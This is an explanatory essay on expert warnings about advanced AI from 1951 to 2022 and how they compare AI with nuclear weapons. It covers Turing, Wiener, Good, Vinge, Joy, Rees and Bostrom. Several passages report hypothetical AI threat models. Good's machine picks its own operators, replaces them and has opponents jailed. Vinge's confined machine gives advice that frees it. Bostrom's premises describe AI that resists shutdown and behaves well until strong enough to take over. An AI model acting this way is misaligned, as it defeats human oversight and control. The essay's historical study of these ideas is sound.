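# Early expert warnings about advanced AI and the comparison with nuclear weapons, 1951 to 2022

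## What the warnings said, and what it means to rank AI above nuclear weapons

Between 1951 and 2022, several well-known scientists, philosophers and technologists warned that machines more intelligent than people might one day take control of the world or destroy humanity. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about this risk, quotes the British mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Similar warnings followed at long intervals from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), the statistician I. J. Good, the computer designer Bill Joy, and the astronomer Martin Rees in *Our Final Century* (2003). The subject reached a wide public in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and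 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both spoke about the same danger.

Some of these people ranked artificial intelligence (AI) above nuclear weapons as a threat, but many specialists disagreed. Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention*, reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or thought them a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral problems.

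People dominate other animals because of their intelligence, not their strength. The worry is that a machine more intelligent than people might gain the same kind of advantage over them. If its goals conflicted with theirs, people might have no way to stop it.

### The basic terms

Human-level AI means a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Surveys of researchers define it differently, so two forecasts of its arrival may be about different things. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest.

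Good gave the best-known account of how the one might lead to the other. He pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at such activities could design a still better machine. He called the resulting runaway growth an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who quoted this passage in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, thought Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anybody's tool. Later writers used the name "control problem" for the issue Good's proviso raised, which is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want.

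The terms for the worst outcomes come from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which describes risks by their scope, intensity and probability. Scope is the size of the group in danger, from one person to all of humankind. Intensity is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it, however much it destroys. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them so badly that they can never again live the sort of life they hoped for. A car theft and a fatal car crash are both personal in scope, but the theft is endurable and the crash is terminal.

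An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom did not count a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that calling such disasters "endurable" does not make them acceptable. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but humanity could recover from it.

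Bostrom used "probability" to mean the best judgement available at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some people feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule it out then. The same standard matters for AI because the feared machine does not yet exist, so there are no past cases to count.

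### How dangerous nuclear weapons are

Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the annual assessment by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use. Some 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States and Russia own roughly 86 per cent of the world total, which peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again in the coming years. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

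People were calling nuclear weapons a threat to the whole species long before most of them had heard of AI. The New York Review of Books describes the manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of "universal death", and Jonathan Schell's 1982 argument that a nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues introduced the nuclear winter hypothesis, which is still the main reason to think a nuclear war could kill people far from any target.

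Nuclear winter would begin with explosions setting cities on fire. The fires would merge into firestorms, whose heat would drive soot upwards. Soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, because it is above the weather that washes out lower soot fairly quickly. It would block sunlight and cool the surface, and harvests would fail in neutral countries as well as in those at war.

Every step is uncertain, and the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how the uncertainties accumulate from one to the next. Researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, whether the blast would put fires out or feed them, and how much soot the rain would remove. The committee also found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer fits the world's arsenals. Its own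 largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The committee ran no models itself, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit, so its report does not estimate the total harm.

According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially. They disagree mostly about whether a nuclear war would send that much soot that high. Scientists at universities and civilian laboratories generally expect severe disruption, while scientists at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons doubt it. Ross, who is openly critical of the weapons laboratories, suspects institutional interest but grants that many of the uncertainties are real. Some university researchers find that even with today's smaller arsenals, a war between the United States and Russia could cool the Earth as much as the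 coldest part of the last Ice Age did.

A commentary at Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites recent research suggesting that nuclear winter could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Billions of deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but billions of people could still be left alive. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* stresses that much would depend on how farming and food supply adapted. On those figures, a nuclear war looks like a global catastrophe that would become existential only if the survivors died out or never rebuilt.

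Bostrom nevertheless counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk. He reasoned that nobody can be sure humanity would survive it, and that civilisation might collapse even if some people lived through the first effects. He also did not know whether humans in stone-age conditions would be hardier than other animals. He did not count a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

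### Four meanings of "a greater threat"

The claim that AI is a greater threat than nuclear weapons can mean at least four things: that an AI disaster would be worse than a nuclear one, that it is more likely, that AI is harder to control or contain, or that the damage would be harder to recover from. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

One reason to rank AI above nuclear weapons is severity. Nuclear war kills indiscriminately through blast, cold and hunger, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might also pursue survivors, or destroy what everyone depends on. In an example from Bostrom, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. No shelter would protect people from that. The comparison is uneven, however, because nuclear warheads exist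 and superintelligence is hypothetical.

The chance of an existential disaster is the chance that some event happens, multiplied by the chance that it proves terminal if it does. A person can therefore consistently think nuclear war more likely this century than a loss of control over AI, and still think AI the more likely cause of extinction, because they expect most nuclear wars to leave survivors. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord was comparing chances of existential catastrophe, rather than chances of war, when he placed AI far above nuclear war in *The Precipice* (2020).

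The argument about control is older. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and, at least for a time, required closely guarded information. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would require only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. The products could also copy themselves. Joy wrote that "A bomb is blown up only once", but one robot can become many. This is a good reason to expect that such technologies would be hard to contain. It has no bearing on how many people would die, and it is weaker if the most dangerous AI needs scarce chips and large, visible plants, much as a bomb programme does.

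Speed is another difficulty with control. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that a machine may act faster than its makers can understand what it is doing, so they realize too late that they should turn it off.

A disaster can spare most lives and still be permanent. Bostrom used the word "crunches" for outcomes in which human life goes on but humanity's potential is lost for good. According to Khatchadourian, he sometimes compares humans, who dominate the planet, with gorillas, fellow primates that are close to dying out. Gorillas still exist, but their future now depends on humans. Survivors of a nuclear war could try to rebuild, whereas people who survived a lost struggle with a superintelligence would still have to deal with it.

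The same risk can rank differently on severity and likelihood. A large asteroid impact, for example, could be worse than any nuclear war but is far less likely. Bostrom estimated that human extinction would probably take an asteroid more than 1 km across, and more likely one of 3 to 10 km. Asteroids of 1 km or more strike only about once in 500,000 years, or roughly one chance in 5,000 per century, and the bigger ones are even rarer.

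### Who made the comparison

Joy made the comparison with nuclear weapons in print fourteen years before Musk did. The Register (2000), a technology news site, reported his view that the new technologies posed greater dangers than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. But he meant genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together, not AI alone.

Musk's version was shorter and concerned only AI. In an August 2014 tweet recommending Bostrom's book, he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" but did not say in which sense.

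Bostrom is linked to the comparison less directly, through a journalist's summary of his book *Superintelligence*. In November 2015 Khatchadourian wrote in the *New Yorker* that, according to the book, true AI might pose a danger exceeding every previous threat from technology, "even nuclear weapons". The article does quote Bostrom comparing humans facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb, but there the bomb stands for AI itself. That same month the newsletter NextDraft's *Barbied Wire* introduced Khatchadourian's sentence with "He essentially argues", and so presented the magazine's phrasing as Bostrom's thesis. Yet in his rough ranking of 2002, Bostrom had placed nuclear war above badly programmed superintelligence as a cause of extinction.

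In Cambridge in October 2016, Hawking said that powerful AI would turn out to be either the best thing in human history or the worst, but he did not mention nuclear weapons. Khatchadourian wrote that Hawking had echoed the warning in Bostrom's book, which could easily suggest that he shared the comparison with nuclear weapons too.

| Date | Who | Claim | Nuclear weapons mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
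| 1951 | Turing | Thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control | No |
| 1960 | Wiener | Learning machines may act too fast for people to correct; one trained on war games might "win" at the cost of national survival | By implication, as "push-button war" |
| 1965 | Good | Machines that design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion | Not in the passage on the explosion |
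| 2000 | Joy | Self-replicating technologies, robots among them, could make humans an endangered species | Yes, as easier to contain |
| 2002 | Bostrom | A badly programmed superintelligence could annihilate humankind | Yes, ranked as the likelier cause of extinction |
| 2003 | Rees | Civilisation has no better than an even chance of surviving the century; AI is one danger among several | Yes, as one of the dangers |
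| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | A superintelligence could cause extinction unless its makers solve the control problem first | Yes, as a historical precedent; the ranking quoted in the press is Khatchadourian's wording |
| August 2014 | Musk | AI calls for great care | Yes, as potentially less dangerous than AI |
| December 2014 | Hawking, to the BBC | Full AI could end the human race | Not in that remark |
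| October 2016 | Hawking, in Cambridge | Powerful AI will be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity | No |
| 2020 | Ord | AI is the largest existential risk of the next hundred years | Yes, ranked far lower |

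## Warnings from 1951 to 2003: Turing, Wiener, Good, Joy and Rees

### Turing on the radio

Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. Turing supposed that engineers would build machines able to learn from experience. He expected such machines to improve quickly once the method worked, because they would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage people would have to expect them "to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear that they would take over.

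Turing gave reasons to think that machines would become cleverer than people, but no reason to think that being cleverer would put them in charge. He also did not say what they would do once in charge. He expected objections from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

Turing was, if anything, milder in another broadcast that year, where the harm he described was to human pride. In a passage quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power "at strategic moments", and thought that the species would still "feel greatly humbled". He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

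### Wiener and the wrong purpose

Wiener cited an existing IBM program that learned to play checkers (draughts). He explained that the simplest game-playing machine gives a fixed numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces lost or freedom of movement, and plays the move that scores highest. A learning machine also keeps a record of past games. It periodically stops playing to work out which weights would have best fitted the games it won, then uses those weights when it resumes. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, the checkers machine clearly outplayed the person who had programmed it.

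Wiener's worry starts with the fact that a machine can use its new weights without anyone understanding them. When a machine learns, its designer no longer understands many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. People can still study those steps, but perhaps only long after the machine has finished the job. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its makers, and Wiener thought the brain would stay ahead at some level for a long time. He compared the human operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because the brain receives no signals about the body's position.

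A machine's speed matters because people may have given it the wrong purpose. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment after machinery kills his son. Magic in such tales grants wishes literally, without regard for what the wisher took for granted. Wiener expected similar results wherever people hand a task to something very unlike themselves without fully conveying what the task is for. He warned that if they also cannot interrupt it, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

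Wiener's example of a war machine combines the two problems. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day control the button in a "push-button war". A checkers program learns from finished games, but a machine couldn't learn from finished wars of this kind, because enough of them to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. The weapons would in any case have changed before the machine could use the experience. The programmers would therefore have to use war games, as armies do when they train officers. A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won, and the machine learns whatever policy does best under that rule. If the rule differs from what the country actually wants, Wiener wrote, the machine is more than likely to find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including national survival.

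To illustrate his sketch, suppose that the umpires award ten points for each enemy missile base destroyed and subtract one for each city lost at home. A first strike that destroys twenty bases but leads to the loss of fifty cities scores 150, while staying at peace scores zero. A machine that recommends the strike is working as its programmers built it to. A human officer trained on the same game would presumably notice that something was wrong, because officers have many wishes that nobody wrote into the rules.

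This was a thought experiment about a machine nobody had built, and Wiener had no data to support "more than likely". His reasoning about scoring rules holds up well. But his example is hard to place in any ranking of AI against nuclear weapons, because the machine makes the decision and the weapons kill people. Someone estimating the two risks separately could count it as either.

Wiener did not expect better machines to remove the difficulty. He wrote that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but that nobody can have both completely. He kept this view in his later book *God & Golem, Inc.* (excerpted in The Marginalian, 2019), where he told readers to expect "an ever more demanding struggle against the limitations of our intelligence" rather than a comfortable hammock where robot slaves would wait on them.

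### Samuel's refutation

Four months later, *Science* printed a reply by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that Wiener relied on. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set.

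Wiener had anticipated this, and near the start of his article he entirely rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He and Samuel were partly talking about different things. Samuel supplied the list of features and the procedure for adjusting their weights, so in one sense everything the program did came from him. But he did not supply the weights that made it a better player than he was, and he could not have listed its moves in advance.

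Good (1962) sided with Wiener, writing in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the cliché about computers doing only what their programs tell them, except when they go wrong, had "begun to wear thin". One of his examples was a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Schoolbooks often draw an extra line down the middle of the triangle. The computer's proof needs no extra line because it matches the triangle AOB, side for side, with its mirror image BOA, and the result follows at once. Good thought this proof was better than anything the programmers would have come up with.

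Samuel was wrong about originality. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves now beat every human player, with moves that their programmers could not have found. His other claim, that a machine has no will of its own, is harder to dismiss, but Wiener's warning holds even if that claim is true. The war-game machine would not need to want anything to launch a first strike. It would be led there by its scoring rule and by what Samuel called "subsidiary" intentions, which are derived by rule from the programmer's own. Samuel's objection does count against stories in which machines come to hate their makers.

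Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nineteen years later, he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on a 1952 paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) liked the paper, in which Wiener had traced the dangers of machines to human stupidity rather than to any independent will. He complained that Wiener had afterwards developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and thought it ironic that Wiener had died too soon to see that his fears were largely unjustified. That was a fair verdict on the computers of 1981. But Samuel also conceded in the drafts that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he expected machines to remain far simpler than brains, and that advances in chip-making had since narrowed the gap.

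Decades after Wiener's article appeared, a user of the internet forum LessWrong wrote in *Norbert Wiener’s paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* that parts of the article overlapped strikingly with the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

### Good and the intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where the two talked about intelligent machines. By 1959 he was writing about an "explosion" in machine design. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he thought this explosion would lead either to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

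Good's most concrete version is from 1962. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but creatures in human form existed for only about the last million. So he reckoned getting from lizard to baby would be mostly a matter of expense, and a small further increase in cost would produce "the baby Newton". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

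In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also surpass them at designing machines. That is close to a matter of definition. His argument depends more on the next step, in which each new machine designs a better one until people are far behind. Good wrote that this explosion would "unquestionably" happen. It will happen only if the gains don't run out, and the strongest remaining objection to his argument is that they might. Suppose each generation of machines is 50 per cent more capable than the last. After ten redesigns they are about 58 times as capable as the first. If instead the first redesign gains 50 per cent, the next 25 and the next 12.5, halving each time, the machines never get past about 2.4 times the starting level. In both cases the first machine is a better designer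 than any person. Which case is closer to the real one depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

In 1962 Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", much as businesses and countries can grow too large. An editor of the volume added that some problems, such as psychical research, might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. The example has aged badly, but the point still holds, because a machine that needs the result of a slow experiment has to wait for it.

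The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence when it is so much easier to make human brains by the usual method. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* quotes Good's reply that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

Good's predicted dates for an ultraintelligent machine were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and he later wrote that it was more probable than not that one would arrive within the twentieth century (reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He was more accurate about the engineering, expecting the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks.

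Good's proviso about docility is circular, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but could trust its answer only if it were already under control. Good proposed something similar in 1982, when he suggested that one might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that stand in the way of an ethical one.

By then Good had also explained why Turing's off switch might fail. In a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, he described a machine that recommends its own operators. It proposes paying them well and picks older men who will not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents publicly ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

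I. J. Good had seen part of this problem in 1962, when he noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, which would remove that obstacle to an intelligence explosion but would not make the machine less selfish.

### "Survival" or "extinction"

Good opened the 1965 paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat, a documentary film-maker, thinks Good had the nuclear arms race in mind, along with war and pollution. The timing is consistent with this. According to the paper's notes, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and January 1963. If Barrat is right, Good saw nuclear weapons as part of the danger and the intelligent machine as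 the way out, which is almost the reverse of the comparison Musk made in 2014.

The report that Good later replaced "survival" with "extinction" is nearly correct. In a short autobiography from 1998, written in the third person, he described the original sentence as his words "during the Cold War" and wrote that he "now suspects" that "extinction" is the right word. He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Good submitted the autobiography when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, after Good's death.

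Good stated this as a suspicion in a note that hardly anyone saw. The paper itself stayed the same, and when Virginia Tech, his university, reissued it as a technical report in 2005, the abstract still began with "The survival of man".

The note was a smaller reversal than Barrat suggests, because Good had already mentioned extermination in 1959 and made his optimism conditional in 1965. His expectations of governments changed more. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and he supposed that an American machine and a Russian one would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. By 1998 he thought rivalry between nations would prevent anyone from staying in control. Others had recognized the danger of this rivalry earlier. Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade that any major nation led by a superior machine would quickly dominate the world,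 and that this guaranteed somebody would try to build one.

Good's paper met with little response. The general fear was already familiar, and Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, began with the ancient notion that people's own devices might overwhelm and destroy them. But Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. In 1970 he asked for an association to consider the matter, and hoped that the implications and safeguards would have been thoroughly discussed by 1980. Muehlhauser's admittedly incomplete timeline of new ideas on the subject has six entries between 1966 and 1988, of which two are Good's own and two feature novels.

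In a 1974 paper, Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening claim and raised the possibility that the machine might make the human race redundant. Good expressed the same doubt 24 years later. Good's argument went mostly untested until Vinge revived it and Bostrom, much later, built on it.

### Vinge on locking the machine up

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He considered superhuman intelligence its essence, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

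Vinge also disputed that people could keep such a machine safely confined. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he asked readers to imagine themselves shut in a house, with limited access to the outside and to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoners. Vinge thought that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

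Vinge's argument works only if the masters act on the prisoner's advice. Masters who ignored all of it would be much safer, but they would have little reason to keep a prisoner. Anyone who wants useful answers from a confined machine still has to decide which ones to trust, so the argument holds even if the figure of a million is far too high.

### Joy's comparison

Joy took up the subject after talking with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil told him that progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with them, and gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided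 better, until nobody could run society without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". He did not predict a revolt by machines. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

Joy also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described another way that machines could displace people. Moravec compared humans with the marsupials of South America, almost all of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. He argued that in a completely free market, superior robots would drive the prices of matter, energy and space beyond what humans could pay. He thought taxes and other government measures could support people, perhaps for a long while, but he expected robots to replace them eventually.

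The comparison with nuclear weapons rests on different grounds, namely that the new technologies would need only knowledge and that their products could copy themselves. (The need for "large-scale activities", which summaries of the article sometimes attach to nuclear weapons, is in his text a point about biological and chemical ones, though the bomb projects were of course enormous too.)

Joy also noted that governments had developed the twentieth century's weapons in their own laboratories, largely for military use, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit and in competition with each other. The same inventions promised cures for diseases and cheap solar power. A state can give up a weapon without giving up anything its citizens use every day, but Joy saw no easy way to give up the dangerous uses of these technologies and keep the benefits. He also remarked that there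 was no profit in publicising the dangers.

Joy's most vivid example of copying was "gray goo", a mass of tiny self-replicating machines that outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust, perhaps after a simple laboratory accident. That scenario had little to do with intelligence. His concern about AI was based on the growth of computing power. He expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to him enough for an intelligent robot. From there he thought it a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, whom he consulted, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

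The comparison is about half right for AI alone. Training a leading model takes scarce chips and large facilities, but the finished model is a set of files that costs very little to copy. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and was familiar with copying there. He considered it a nuisance that could at worst bring down a network. His main fear was copying in the physical world, where robots still need human-run factories and supply chains to produce more robots.

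Joy also used the bomb as a precedent. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Hitler would get nuclear weapons, and Joy mainly blamed momentum for its continuing after Germany's defeat. The physicists went ahead with the first test despite a calculation that put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. In June 1946 the United States submitted the Baruch Plan, for international control of nuclear technology, to the United Nations, which never adopted it, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The proposal is drastic, but it follows from his premise that knowledge alone is enough to do the damage, in which case guarding materials won't help.

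Joy's warning drew attention immediately, unlike Good's. On 16 March 2000, the week Joy's article appeared, the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* published a response it had requested from the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer. In *Bill Joy, 15 years on*, Sawyer (2015) recalled the article as an "antitechnology manifesto". Joy would have rejected that label, since he had insisted that he was not a Luddite. In October 2000, Dixon (2000) still introduced the article as controversial in *Manifest Technology*, a piece for a New Jersey newspaper.

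The best-known reply came in April 2000 from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. They accused Joy of tunnel vision, arguing that he had followed each technology into the future as though nothing else would change, when societies and technologies continually shape each other. Genetically modified food supported their argument, because public protest had held it back while the science advanced. They thought self-copying nanotechnology was too distant to worry about as Joy did, and they doubted that robots would soon manage the social side of human intelligence.

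Their general point is still sound. Anyone who projects a technology forward while holding laws, markets and public opinion fixed will overstate the danger. Nuclear weapons are some evidence for this, because no state has used one in war since 1945. But a society may still respond too late, and Joy wrote his article to provoke a response. The doubt about social ability is less convincing now that people hold long conversations with AI systems every day.

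### Rees's even odds

In *Our Final Century*, Rees gave present civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the twenty-first century. Civilisation could collapse and leave a great many people alive, so this is not an estimate of the chance of human extinction, though the two are easy to confuse because the book's subtitle asks whether the human race will survive. Rees has said that he wanted a question mark after the title, that the British publisher removed it, and that the American publisher changed "Century" to "Hour".

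Rees's fifty-fifty odds cover nuclear war, engineered germs, runaway nanotechnology, environmental damage and other dangers, and superintelligent machines are only one of many. Rees worried a good deal about biology, and bet $1,000 that by 2020 a single act of bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties. The fifty-fifty figure was his own judgement, and he did not claim to have calculated it. He was an eminent astronomer who had read widely outside his field, and he later helped to found a centre at Cambridge to study such risks.

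Rees gave a single figure for all dangers together, so it cannot be used to rank AI against nuclear weapons. If seven independent dangers each had a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation this century, the chance of escaping all seven would be about 48 per cent, close to Rees's figure. The total could also be near a half if engineered germs accounted for almost all of the risk and AI for almost none.

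## Nick Bostrom's argument, from his 2002 ranking of risks to Superintelligence

### The 2002 ranking

A year before Rees gave a single figure for all the dangers combined, Bostrom had tried to rank them. His 2002 paper lists eleven "bangs", sudden disasters that would wipe out intelligent life on Earth, roughly from most to least likely in his view. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. His case for it resembled Joy's: an attack looked easier to develop than a defence, and the attacker would need no rare isotopes or large plants. Nuclear holocaust came second. The third was the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off, and the fourth was "badly programmed superintelligence". Engineered germs, asteroids and runaway global warming came further down.

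Bostrom offered this order tentatively, as a basis for discussion. He gave no separate probability for each risk, only an estimate for all existential risks together. He thought it would be misguided to put that below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher.

In the same paper he called nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the twenty-first century, which seems inconsistent with ranking nuclear war second out of eleven. One explanation is that the list covers only sudden extinction. Superintelligence also appears among what he called "shrieks", outcomes in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible. In that scenario, a flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. Bostrom thought the shrieks had substantial probability. Nuclear war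 could also cause existential disaster if the survivors never rebuilt, but he thought outcomes of that sort much less likely than sudden extinction.

AI could therefore come second on the shared list and first overall. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nuclear war has a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 1 per cent chance of leaving survivors who never recover, while superintelligence has a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 4 per cent chance of producing a shriek. Nuclear war is then more likely to cause extinction, but its total risk is 5 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for superintelligence. Bostrom never made this calculation, and by "preludes" he may only have meant that the newer technologies, taken together, were worse than the bomb.

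In 2002, Bostrom advised developing superintelligence early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point whatever they did, and that once it existed it could help with the other risks, for example by advising on policy and speeding up defences against nanotechnology.

### How a book on many risks became a book on AI

Some years later, Bostrom was struggling with a long book about existential risks, with draft chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. According to Khatchadourian, many of these problems came to seem less compelling to him, while the chapter on AI kept growing. Eventually he pasted that chapter into a new file, which became *Superintelligence*. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks, popular media and science fiction had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics had stayed away because they did not want to be confused with "flaky,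 crackpot" people.

The 2002 paper already gave a reason to focus on superintelligence over the other risks. Superintelligence would reduce those risks if it turned out well, and they would no longer matter if it turned out badly. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence was probably the last challenge humanity would ever face, whether people succeeded or failed.

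By 2014 Bostrom had become much warier of developing AI quickly. He warned that solving some technical problems in AI might do harm, because it would advance machine intelligence more than the methods of controlling it. He still saw one strong argument for haste. Almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century, and a superintelligence that went well could probably prolong their lives, so someone who cares only about people who already exist has more reason to accept the risk.

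### The argument in outline

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, spread his argument over many chapters and qualified it heavily. He told readers that many of the book's points were probably wrong. Reduced to its premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. People can build human-level AI, and may well do so this century.
2. Superintelligence could follow quickly, because AI systems would help to improve AI.
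3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources (instrumental convergence).
5. A system with harmful goals may behave well until it is strong enough not to.
6. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everybody else.
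7. People would therefore get only one chance, so they must solve the control problem beforehand.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. "Default" means what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. He did not give a probability there, and he spent much of the book on ways to avoid such a catastrophe.

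The claim that human-level AI is possible needs the least defence today, and most of the dispute is about what would happen after it arrived. Bostrom defined human-level AI as a machine with common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of subjects. He thought it somewhat likely to arrive this century, but said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

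### How fast machines might improve

Bostrom built his case for a rapid rise on two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Its intelligence I then grows at a rate equal to the first divided by the second:

dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

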